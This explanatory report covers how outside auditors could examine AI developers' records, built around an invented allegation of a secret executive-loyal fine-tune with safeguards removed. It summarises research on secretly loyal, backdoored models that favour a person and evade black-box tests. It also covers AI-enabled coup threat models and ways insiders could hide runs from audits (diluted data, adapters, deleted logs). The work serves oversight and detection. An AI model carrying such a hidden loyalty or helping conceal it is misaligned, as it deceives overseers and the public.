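# Forensic examination of AI training and deployment records by outside auditors

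## What the auditor is asked to find out, and where the records are

In a forensic examination of records, an examiner tries to establish what happened from the traces that ordinary work leaves behind. Accountants do this with ledgers and bank statements. At a company that develops large AI models, the traces are mostly digital, such as code history, data files, and records of which computers ran which jobs and who logged in. An auditor here means an outside technical examiner whom the company gives access to its non-public records and systems in order to test a claim. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of the leading developers, graded on four AI Assurance Levels by how little the auditor has to take on the company's word. They want auditors' access to include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing capacity,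 governance records and interviews with staff.

In an invented case, an employee of a frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable) says that a few executives had a model fine-tuned to favour them and now use it in-house with its safeguards off. She has no documents. The company denies the claim and agrees to let an auditor investigate.

### Two questions in one allegation

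A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and training adjusts those numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training. So the first half of what the employee says is a claim of undisclosed training, meaning training of any size that the company has hidden from people entitled to know about it, such as the board or the safety staff. If the training gave the model a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, the model has a secret loyalty.

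The second half concerns internal-only use, meaning use of a model inside the company that never passes through a public product. This is not suspicious in itself, since developers routinely run unreleased models to test them and to write code. The employee objects to the purpose of the use and to how few people know that purpose.

Either half could be true without the other. The executives might have commissioned the fine-tune and never used it, or they might be using the company's ordinary model for a purpose they don't want to disclose.

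The phrase "with its safeguards off" applies to both halves. Refusals trained into the weights help stop a model from assisting with a cyberattack, as does separate software that screens requests and answers. Removing the refusals usually requires more training, but the screening can be turned off by changing a setting, which some users may have permission to do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety goals, includes "exemptions to classifier guards" for trusted users among its existing arrangements. An exemption may therefore be proper, but an auditor who finds one still has to ask who approved it and what the user did next.

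### Why the allegation deserves an examination

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the underlying worry. Anyone trying to seize a state has long needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the offices running, and these people can block the attempt if enough of them refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would make their consent unnecessary.

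From there the argument takes two routes that match the employee's allegation. The head of an AI project could train systems that pass every security test and then, once an army or a ministry depends on them, act for him. Since developers use AI to build the next generation of AI, a secretly loyal model could also plant its loyalty in its successors. The other route is exclusive access. A handful of insiders might have sole use of a model far better at strategy, persuasion or hacking than anything available outside, and could build up their power with it before anyone else knew of it. (Davidson and his co-authors also discuss leaders who openly staff the state with AI loyal to themselves, but nobody needs a forensic examination to notice that.)

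The full coup scenario assumes AI that can replace soldiers and civil servants, which is a strong assumption. The case for an examination does not require AI that capable, because a model that quietly slants the advice a board receives would be worth finding even if there were no risk of a coup.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists "an executive at an AI company" among the people a secretly loyal model might serve. The newsletter Policy Gradients raises the concern that, when government uses AI, the only agencies in a position to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has great leverage over the companies and a motive of its own. The ICML paper also points to xAI's Grok 4, a deployed model that consulted Elon Musk's views before it answered some politically sensitive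 questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. Anyone could observe it, but Grok's outputs could not show whether somebody had trained the model to behave this way. xAI's training records could help to answer that question.

### From data to use

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) openly built a small-scale version of roughly what the employee describes. They took three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned each to favour one politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was meant to behave as a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it. Their experiment provides real figures for the steps involved in making any model.

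The work starts with data, and Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 synthetic conversations written by other AI models. Some demonstrated the loyalty, while others showed the model refusing because the request involved a different politician or the user held no extreme views. In a company, a data team normally stores files like these and keeps some catalogue of where each came from and who filtered it. The recorded path from source data, through each processing step, to the finished model is called the data lineage. If an AI model wrote the data, that model's usage records are another trace, though another team or company may hold them.

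Next, engineers write the training code and a file of settings that specifies which model to start from, which data to read, and how strongly each batch of examples should change the weights. Both are usually kept in a shared repository, which the engineering teams maintain and which stores each change with a name and a date. Many people can sometimes read such a repository. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects. An executive who wanted to keep a project secret would therefore have good reason to store its code and settings elsewhere.

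In reinforcement learning, the model learns by attempting tasks rather than from a file of examples. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A loyalty installed this way might leave no collection of loyal answers in the data store, so the auditor would have to read the scoring code, or the instructions to the graders, to see which behaviour scored highly.

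A training run is one execution of the training program, from the first adjustment of the weights to the last. It needs GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and a large developer has thousands of them wired together in a cluster. Staff submit a job to a scheduler, a program that queues requests and assigns chips. The scheduler keeps a log, a file in which it records each event with a date. A typical entry gives the account that submitted the job, the start and end times and the number of GPUs. The auditor can multiply the number of GPUs by the job's length in hours to get the GPU-hours used. The infrastructure team holds this log. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider also has billing records, which the company's executives do not control.

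However, the loyal model may not have had a training job of its own. Lamerton and Roger also mixed their loyal examples with harmless conversations until only 3.125% of the data was loyal, and the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They diluted the data by adding more harmless conversations, while keeping the number of exposures to loyal examples at about 48,000. Somebody who slipped that material into the data for an official run would leave no unexplained job in the scheduler's log.

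During a training run, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training. They sit in the company's storage system, usually in the care of the research or infrastructure team, with a size, a date and an owner. The auditor compares hashes to check whether a stored checkpoint is the same file that somebody later put into service. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. This works less well for small fine-tunes. Lamerton and Roger, for example, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original ones. The original file and its hash stay the same, so an auditor who looks only for full-sized checkpoints will miss the adapter.

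Serving a model means loading its weights onto GPUs and giving it an address inside the company's network so that people can use it. The model often runs with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text each time. The team that runs the serving platform should have a record of which weights went to which address, with which system prompt and what screening. In the invented case, a few sentences in the system prompt could make a model favour the executives without any training, in which case the employee would be right about nearly everything except the fine-tune.

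Deployment records list which model weights should be in use at a given address. Confirming that those weights are in use is hard enough that Anthropic made it a research project. By October 2026, the company had a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to sign all its internal traffic of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to make tampering detectable.

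Finally, the auditor may be asked who used the model. The security team normally keeps the sign-in records, and the serving platform may also keep the prompts and answers. Some users are agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, like those at OpenAI whose conduct METR and Redwood Research investigated in 2026. An agent may work under its own account or an employee's, so the account name alone may not show who used the model. In-house use can also come up in court. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a hidden recording device. According to a filing that The Indian Express describes, the engineer had allegedly used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors could have learned of this from the tool's logs, a device or a witness, but an auditor would look in the logs first.

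The records are therefore spread across four or five teams and perhaps an outside supplier. Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying conduct by human or AI insiders. This goal suggests that Anthropic does not have such records yet, although its roadmap doesn't state that. At the invented company, the auditor would spend the first days asking each team what records it keeps and for how long.

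### Records, behaviour and written rules

An auditor could also question the model instead of examining the records. Lamerton and Roger tried this on models they had trained to favour a particular politician. They used five fixed techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the first words of its answer, and collected 30 answers for each technique on each model. When the tester did not know which politician the model favoured, the techniques detected nothing, even if the tester knew the circumstances that triggered the loyalty. When the tester knew the politician, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers, depending on the size of the model. No technique exposed it in more than 3.3% of answers from the models trained with diluted data.

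The auditor in the invented case is in the better of these positions, because the employee has said whom the model favours, but it is still a poor one. An automated testing agent called Petri did little better until it had both the name and the trigger. With both, the untrained models also produced answers that looked loyal, and the smallest did so in 70% of its runs. The models and samples were small, and nobody looked inside the weights, an approach Lamerton and Roger think might work better.

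They had more success with the training data. They gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. Where 12.5% of the data was loyal, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the loyal set. At 3.125%, one of three did. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about twelve loyal conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. That may be enough for an auditor, since a single loyal conversation is reason to investigate further, but the auditor needs to have the right data file. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to craft data that passes such monitoring entirely, in which case only the model's behaviour or weights could reveal the loyalty.

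Behavioural tests are also limited to the models that the company hands over. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole organisation, because harm can arise from a model that no outsider ever uses. In the invented case, the executives' model is the one the company would be least likely to hand over. The auditor would learn that there was another model to ask for by finding an unfamiliar checkpoint in storage, or an address on the internal network that nobody can explain.

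Reviewing written policy is a separate task. The reviewer finds out what the company has promised, and to whom, by reading documents such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has sections on risk reports, governance and external review. The auditor of records also needs this information, because judging whether something was undisclosed depends on knowing who was entitled to be told. A policy is weak evidence of what people or models actually do. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes published rules from Anthropic and OpenAI that models should not favour their maker or push an agenda, and reports that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies'.

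A policy review can still find a fault that an auditor would miss by examining only the logs and the model. Suppose the invented company's rules let the chief executive approve a fine-tune alone, without telling anyone. The scheduler's log would show the job under the proper account, the approval would be on file, and the auditor would find every record in order.

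## Why finding no record proves less than finding one

Suppose the auditor at the invented company searches the records for a month and finds no sign of the fine-tune. The executives will say this clears them. How far it clears them depends on a distinction financial auditors make between the claim that the events in a set of books happened and the claim that the books include every event.

### Occurrence and completeness

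The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lists several claims that a company makes when it publishes accounts. One is occurrence, meaning that the recorded transactions took place. Another is completeness, meaning that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. A company that wants to look richer than it is can make the first claim false by recording sales that never happened, or the second by leaving out a debt.

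Auditors test these claims by working in opposite directions. For occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the ledger and looks for evidence of the event. If the ledger lists a sale of 40 pumps in March, there should be an order, a delivery receipt and a payment into the bank. Accountants call this vouching. It can never reveal a sale that nobody entered, even if the auditor checks every entry, because every item checked comes from the ledger. For completeness, the auditor has to start outside the ledger, perhaps with the warehouse's delivery notes, and check whether each delivery has a matching entry. Ideally the auditor starts from records the company doesn't control, since the PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

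To look for the alleged secret fine-tune, the auditor has to test whether the training records are complete. This means starting with things that a run might leave outside the scheduler's log, such as an adapter in storage, a cloud provider's bill or an engineer's recollection, and trying to match each to a recorded job. Working in the other direction, from each logged job to its code, data and checkpoint, would only show that the recorded runs were real, which nobody disputes.

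A single piece of evidence may be enough to show that something happened. If the auditor finds an adapter that makes the model favour the executives, and can show who trained it and why, the state of the other records hardly matters. The company's denial is much harder to establish, because it has to be true of every machine on every day.

### From "no trace" to "no run"

The executives' defence, set out in full, has four premises:

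1. Every training run leaves a trace.
2. The auditor saw every system that could hold a trace.
3. Nobody altered or removed the traces.
4. The auditor would have recognised a trace on seeing it.

If all of these are true and the auditor found nothing, there was no run. The logic is valid, so any doubt has to be about a premise.

A training run on a company's own cluster nearly always leaves a trace at the time, because it touches systems that several teams maintain. But a small fine-tune can also run on one rented machine that an executive pays for privately, and the company's systems may then hold no trace of the training. Logs also expire. If the company deletes its scheduler logs after 90 days, they won't show last year's runs, even if nobody did anything wrong. The best reason to expect evidence anyway is the employee's claim that the executives are still using the model. If they are,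 its weights must be in storage somewhere, and on chips whenever it runs, regardless of what happened to the logs. This helps if the model runs on the company's machines, but not if the executives run it from the rented machine or deleted it after using it for a month.

Auditors usually learn which systems exist by asking the company, so any belief that they saw everything depends on the company's list. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information, or the controls over it, before using it as evidence. A frontier developer has many checkpoints, research models, partner previews and customer fine-tunes, some of them in data centres that a customer controls. Brundage and colleagues describe a common failure, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the flagship product and assumes it represents the rest. An auditor can guard against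 this by compiling a separate list from purchase records, cloud invoices and interviews with the people who set up the machines. If the company refuses access to something on that list without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as other kinds of auditor do. This doesn't help with systems the auditor never learns about, because the company never has to refuse access to them.

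Whoever could order a secret run could perhaps also order somebody to delete the evidence. Financial auditors get little training in detecting such tampering, and the PCAOB doesn't expect them to be experts in authenticating documents, only to do more work when a document looks wrong. Executives can reply that the traces of one run sit with several teams, so a forger would have to change all of them consistently, and that there are technical ways to expose tampering. This reply works better against forgery than against deletion, because a forger has to invent a story that fits the other records, while someone who deletes a log only has to leave a gap that looks like the ordinary gaps around it.

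Finally, the auditor might see the evidence and not recognise it, because nobody would give the job a name that revealed its purpose. The fine-tune could be logged as a routine test under a legitimate account, or the loyal examples could make up 3% of the data for an official run, as in Lamerton and Roger's diluted mixtures. The allegation helps a great deal here, because the employee can say who was involved and roughly when. The auditor can then pull every job from those accounts and dates and ask its owner to explain it. The PCAOB permits such targeted selection but warns that the results cannot be projected to items the auditor did not select. Finding nothing wrong with jobs from the executives' own accounts is therefore only weak evidence about jobs that somebody else ran for them.

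Despite these objections, the auditor might be able to draw a narrower conclusion, that no run above a certain size took place on the named clusters between the named dates, unless someone altered the logs.

### Putting numbers on a clean result

The four premises are all matters of degree. The examination's detection rate is the chance that all of them hold when there really was a run. If each has an 88% chance of holding, and they are independent, the rate is 0.88 to the fourth power, or about 60%. But they are probably not fully independent, because a person careful enough to use an unlisted machine will probably take care over job names and logs too. The rate against a careful person is therefore lower than the average.

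Suppose a company's board thinks, before the examination, that there is a 20% chance the allegation is true. The examination catches 60% of real cases but also wrongly flags 5% of innocent companies, perhaps because a safety team had built its own loyal model to study. Among 1,000 companies facing the same allegation on the same evidence, the allegation would be true of 200, and the examination would flag 120 of them and miss 80. It would be false of the other 800, and the examination would flag 40 and clear 760. Of the 160 flagged companies, 120 are guilty, so a positive result raises the board's belief from 20% to 75%. Of the 840 cleared companies, 80 are guilty, so a negative result lowers it to about 9.5%.

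Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers in terms of odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A positive result multiplies the odds by 60/5, or 12, which raises them to 3 to 1. A negative result multiplies them by 40/95, which reduces them by a factor of only about 2.4, to 1 to 9.5.

The table varies the detection rate and keeps the other figures the same.

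| Real cases caught | Belief after a positive result | Belief after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 60% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 83% | 1.3% |

At a detection rate of 10%, a clean result barely changes the board's belief, which falls from 20% to 19.1%. As the detection rate rises, a clean result becomes much more informative, while a positive result soon stops improving because false alarms limit it. If 60% of real cases are caught, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise belief after a positive result from 75% to 94% but leave belief after a clean result at about 9%.

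Finding no record therefore does not always prove less than finding one. At a detection rate of 95%, the two results shift the odds equally, by a factor of 19, and at higher rates the clean result is the stronger evidence. An examination might come close to 95% for a months-long run on thousands of chips, but the rate could be nearer 10% for a fine-tune that trains only an adapter. A single figure for "undisclosed training" would hide that difference, so the auditor should give a separate estimate for each size of run.

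A second examination helps less if it relies on the same records as the first. If it had an independent 60% chance of catching each real case, two clean results would lower the board's belief to about 4%. But if both auditors read the same scheduler log, and the job was never in it, the second examination adds nothing. In general, according to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

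A company could measure the auditors' detection rate by having a trusted team hide a harmless run, telling nobody else, and seeing whether they find it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which testers attack the verification tools themselves, but only for the most demanding of their four kinds of audit.

### What each level of audit should detect

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much access an auditor gets and what the auditor should be able to find with it. Brundage and colleagues give rough costs for the levels, "with very high uncertainty", but no detection rates.

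| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What it should detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model; the company's written statements; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs; records of how the company allocates computing power; parts of the training data; interviews across several teams | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence; practice that departs from policy; cherry-picked test results |
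| AAL-3, high | All models, including their weights; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs, if the compute accounting is adequate |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout; checks on the chips; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and models with their safeguards removed |

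Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things that AAL-1 and AAL-2 cannot detect. An AAL-2 auditor gets training logs and records of computing power, but sees only samples and assumes that they represent the rest and that the company isn't actively lying. Most of the work is in effect vouching, or checking recorded items against evidence. AAL-3 adds full compute accounting, in which the auditor starts from the chips the company had and works out what all of them were doing, so it can test whether the records are complete. Even then, Brundage and colleagues promise only to find "major" runs, above an agreed size, and they concede that colluding insiders or tampered monitoring could defeat this check.

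The employee alleges a small fine-tune and a model with its safeguards turned off. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out both. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 was infeasible and AAL-3 was very difficult at best. They guessed that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

These are expert judgements, not derived from trials, and they concern routine audits, in which the auditor has no particular suspicion to follow. An auditor with AAL-2 access and the employee's names and dates might well find the fine-tune. That find would be as good as one made at AAL-4 if the auditor could authenticate it, but the low level would matter if the auditor found nothing.

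It is hard to tell whether practice has advanced since January. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practicable by the middle of 2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting company secrets. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduced a think tank that promotes such audits and had plans for pilots, but not yet results. California has gone furthest in law. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills, one setting standards for organisations that would employ AI evaluators and the other creating a register of evaluators. But according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a group of experts has until November to advise on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who backed both bills, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the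 companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would forbid AAL-3 auditors to take money from the company they audit.

### South Africa's uranium

Nuclear inspectors have tested the completeness of a whole country's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and for a long time it mostly checked what they declared. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, people who worked on IAEA inspections recall how that changed in the early 1990s. After Iraq and North Korea, they decided that it was not enough to check "correctness", meaning that a state has what it says it has. They also needed to check "completeness", meaning that it has nothing else.

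South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and in October gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in some reactors and in bombs. As the Belfer Center at Harvard points out, South Africa did not mention a weapons programme. It had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then taken them apart and melted down the uranium before the inspectors came. The IAEA's member states, who had not officially heard about this, asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

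The inspectors could not search an entire country, but they could use a physical fact. An enrichment plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It sorts the uranium fed into it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder. Hence, for any period:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the remainder + losses

If someone had removed part of the product and left it off the list, the right-hand side would be too small. For example, a tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kg of uranium-235. If the listed product contains 4 kg and the remainder 2 kg, about a kilogram is missing.

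The figures had to come from old plant records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa at first offered only the operating records of its pilot plant. The team considered these insufficient and also obtained the accounting records, the records of a second, larger plant, and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. States had to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. One inspector says in the PNNL conversations that the test was possible only because nobody had thrown them away. The team reconstructed 15 years of production with hand calculators. They also sent samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries for dating, and the tests all gave the right dates.

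By September 1992 the team had found the pilot plant's electricity, feed and product records consistent with one another and with South Africa's declared output. The uranium-235 balance, however, did not close at either plant. The IAEA's explanation was that managers had measured the valuable enriched product properly but the nearly worthless remainder badly. The agency published no figure for the discrepancy. South Africa had also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. The team concluded that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

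It used the same words about Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. Inspectors had visited a metal shed there, which their hosts described as a store and workshop, and found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at the site. As far as anyone knows, nobody had, but the site had two shafts the weapons programme had completed in 1976 and 1977 for underground tests.

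On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons programme. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy its documents, and they finished the day before his speech, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The inspectors meanwhile went back through many thousands of plant records, including those from periods when the pilot plant was shut down, and reduced that plant's discrepancy to within the normal uncertainty of such data. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant could have produced only about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The IAEA had still not resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant. No one could tell from records how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the weapons programme, because the organisations involved had regarded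 it as ordinary metal and had not recorded it.

Small corrections to South Africa's declared stock of highly enriched uranium went on for years. Some of the uranium was in thousands of waste drums on a hill among cobras and pythons, and the inspectors struggled to draw a proper random sample. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) reports that the measurements eventually added a relatively small amount to the declared stock.

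South Africa's list of highly enriched uranium had therefore been very nearly complete, but it had left out the uranium's purpose. One of the inspectors maintained long afterwards that the quantity alone revealed this purpose, since nobody would make so much to fuel one research reactor, and that the IAEA would have had to say so if de Klerk had not. The 1992 report contains no such claim, but the quantities support him. Albright estimates that by 1991 South Africa had sent about 85 kg to the reactor and about 478 kg to the weapons programme. An AI company could likewise give the auditor an honest list of every model and conceal what one of them was for.

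In other respects, the auditor of an AI company is worse off than the inspectors were. Depleted uranium can still be measured years later, whereas a GPU-hour leaves only what was recorded at the time. Matching chips against jobs is the nearest equivalent to the uranium balance, and a small fine-tune could easily fall within its margin of error. South Africa was also unusually cooperative by then and let the inspectors go wherever they asked.

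After the inspectors finished examining South Africa's weapons records, they burned them in the desert so that nobody could use them to build the bombs again. South Africa told the inspectors that there were no other copies, but they had no way to check.

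## Version control: the history of code, settings and system prompts

Nearly all software engineers use a version-control system, a program that stores each successive state of a set of files so that they can see what changed and restore an earlier version if something breaks. The most common one is Git. At an AI company, the files usually include the training code and the settings for each run, and often the system prompts. If someone at the invented company kept the files for the executives' fine-tune in Git, as engineers usually do, Git may still hold them even if that person deleted them a week later.

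### How Git stores a change

A repository is a folder of files together with their history. When an engineer finishes a piece of work, she records it as a commit. The commit captures the state of every file and contains the hash of the previous commit (its parent), a message describing the change, and a name and date for both the author and the committer. The author wrote the change, and the committer entered it into the repository. They are usually the same person, but they differ if, for example, one engineer applies a change that another emailed her.

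Git identifies each commit by a hash of everything in it, including the hash of its parent, so the commits form a chain. If an engineer alters one line in a commit from last March, that commit gets a new hash. The next commit still contains the old hash, so she has to make a new version of that commit too, which changes its hash, and so on up to the present. Git has commands that do this in seconds. The resulting history is consistent, and an auditor who saw nothing else could not tell that it had been changed.

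A branch is a label on the latest commit in a line of work, and it moves forward as engineers add commits. Engineers often start a branch for each task and ask a colleague to review it when they finish. If the reviewer approves, they merge the branch into the main one, either by creating a commit with two parents or by squashing the branch into a single new commit. Squashing keeps the main history tidy, but it leaves out the intermediate steps, including anything the author removed before the review. Once no branch leads to the old commits, Git's routine clean-up can delete them.

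### Content and order, names and dates

Suppose the company had emailed the hash of its latest commit to a law firm on 1 March. An auditor who receives the repository in October can recompute that hash. If it matches, the files in that commit and in every earlier commit in its chain existed by 1 March in exactly their present form. The order is certain as well, since nobody can include a parent's hash in a commit before the parent exists. All of this depends on the law firm's copy. (A trusted timestamp, in which an outside service signs a hash together with the time, does the same job more formally.)

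Most repositories use an old hash function, SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. But they had to construct both files together, so their method does not let anyone swap an existing commit for another. A more practical weakness is that the match covers only the commits that led to the one the law firm knew about. Someone can delete an unmerged branch without changing any hash on the main branch, so a match doesn't show that the history is complete.

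Names and dates are much weaker evidence, because Git takes them from the engineer's computer. She types in her name and email address when she sets up Git, which doesn't check them. The date comes from her computer's clock unless she specifies another. She could therefore record a commit today under a colleague's name with last March's date, and the hash would protect those false details from later alteration. Some companies require engineers to sign commits with a cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that someone who had the key made the commit, but the date still comes from the signer's computer.

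### Traces outside the history

To test the names and dates in a commit, the auditor needs records that the commit's writer did not create. Engineers share commits by pushing (uploading) them to a central server. The server can log which account signed in, when, and which commit each branch pointed to before and after the push. The auditor can use the before and after commits to detect a force push, which replaces a branch's history with a different one.

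The server, or the hosting service that runs it, also stores the comments and approvals from each review. These are not part of Git, so the auditor has to request them separately from the repository. Many companies automatically build and test each new commit, and log its hash and the time. Backups preserve the repository as it stood on particular dates. The project's engineers also have copies on their own computers, normally with the full history up to their last download. To hide a rewrite of the central history, an executive would also have to have the backups and engineers' copies altered or deleted.

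The auditor can use these traces to estimate when somebody made a commit. Suppose a commit is dated 3 March. If the build log lists its hash on 4 March, the commit existed by then and the date is believable. If one of its ancestors is a merge that the server created on 10 May, the commit can't be older than 10 May, so the date is wrong. A commit dated in March that first reached the server in September is harder to judge, because engineers sometimes keep work on a laptop for months, and the auditor would want to examine the laptop.

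Most of these records belong to the company under examination. If it uses an outside hosting service, the service's logs are harder for executives to alter, but the company's administrators can usually delete a whole repository.

### What to search for

No auditor can read every commit at a large developer. The names and dates from the employee narrow the search, and the auditor can also look for changes that a secret fine-tune would probably have required.

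The settings file for a training run specifies the data the program should read. The auditor can extract every data location that has ever appeared in such a file, including deleted ones, and compare the list with the company's data catalogue. This tests whether the catalogue is complete, because the list is compiled from a separate source. The search will also turn up many abandoned test files, so a location missing from the catalogue is only a reason to ask the person who added it to the settings file what it held.

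An auditor reading the history of the reinforcement learning scoring code would easily spot a line that awards two extra points to answers defending the chief executive. Someone careful to hide the bias would instead write something that sounds reasonable, such as an instruction to the graders to penalise "unfounded speculation about company leadership", and the auditor would then have to find out which answers lost points because of it.

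The company's software might also treat certain people differently, for instance by skipping a filter, sending their requests to another model or not logging their requests. Searching for the executives' names will probably fail, since programmers tend to use account numbers or a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an account. Auditors will do better to search for the exemption itself and then list everybody who has it.

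To find system-prompt edits that skipped review, the auditor can try to match every commit on the branch that supplies the live service to an approval recorded on the server. Some commits will have no approval, and others may have one from an administrator who overrode the rule or one that came after the edit went live. Engineers legitimately bypass normal review in emergencies, so the auditor should ask for the reason and check whether anyone recorded it at the time. The auditor should then compare the prompt in the repository with the one in service, because an edit made directly on the live system leaves no commit.

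### The code at FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried ran it and owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was FTX's largest customer. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy for taking billions of dollars of customers' money, much of it through Alameda. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Judge Parker, 2026). At the trial, prosecutors showed the jury parts of FTX's repository.

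Ordinary FTX customers could not withdraw more than their accounts held, and if their bets went badly, FTX's software sold their holdings to cover the loss. Alameda was exempt from both rules. *The FTX jury suffers through a code review* (Lopatto, 2023) describes a commit of 31 July 2019 by Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. The commit, titled "OTC trades and transfers to special accounts", added two columns to the database of accounts. One of them, `allow_negative`, was a flag that let an account's balance fall below zero. A second change on the same day, also under Singh's username, turned the flag on.

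Singh's code let flagged accounts skip the check that they had enough money to make a withdrawal, according to *The FTX trial, day four*, an issue of Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed. Gary Wang, the chief technology officer, later changed the code to exempt them from liquidation too. On the day of Singh's commit, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

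Citation Needed dates the commit to 1 August, which nobody seems to have disputed, but the date may depend on the time zone. Singh was working from California at the time and FTX was based in Hong Kong, so the same moment could have fallen on different dates in the two places. Git stores each commit's offset from universal time, so anyone with the repository could check the date.

According to the Cyprus Mail (2022), the Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint of December 2022 said Bankman-Fried ordered the software change in mid-2020. That date is about a year too late, though the commission may have meant a later step. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), another American regulator, brought a civil case against Singh. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) alleges that he created the flag in 2019, that other executives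 later extended it to Alameda's trading accounts, and that in August 2020 he wrote code that would send an alert instead of liquidating Alameda. Bankman-Fried testified that the flag grew out of a crisis in 2020, when overloaded software nearly liquidated Alameda and he suggested an alert or a delay. The flag was about a year old by then, so his account fits the alert, and perhaps the extension, better than it fits the flag itself.

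The flag let Alameda borrow, but a number in the database determined how much. The jury saw the final limit, about $65 billion, but had to rely on Wang's testimony for the earlier ones. He said that Alameda kept running into its limit and that Bankman-Fried kept asking him to raise it, first to $1 billion and then to a number Alameda was unlikely ever to reach. Reports of his testimony disagree on the original limit, which was "a few hundred million" according to Lopatto and "a few million dollars" according to Citation Needed. A commit would have recorded the original limit, but changing a number in a database doesn't create one.

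FTX's website also displayed the size of an insurance fund, which was supposed to cover losses that liquidation could not. Singh had written code that calculated the figure by multiplying the daily trading volume by a random number near 7,500, dividing the result by a billion and adding that to the figure already on display. After a day with $10 billion of trading, the fund would appear to grow by about $75,000. This code comes close to proving the deception by itself, because the calculation had nothing to do with the money in the fund. Citation Needed points out that it is hard to think of an honest reason for a number that grows at random, whereas someone might honestly forget to update a fixed one. The code could not show whether the real fund was larger or smaller than the published figure, but Wang testified that it was smaller.

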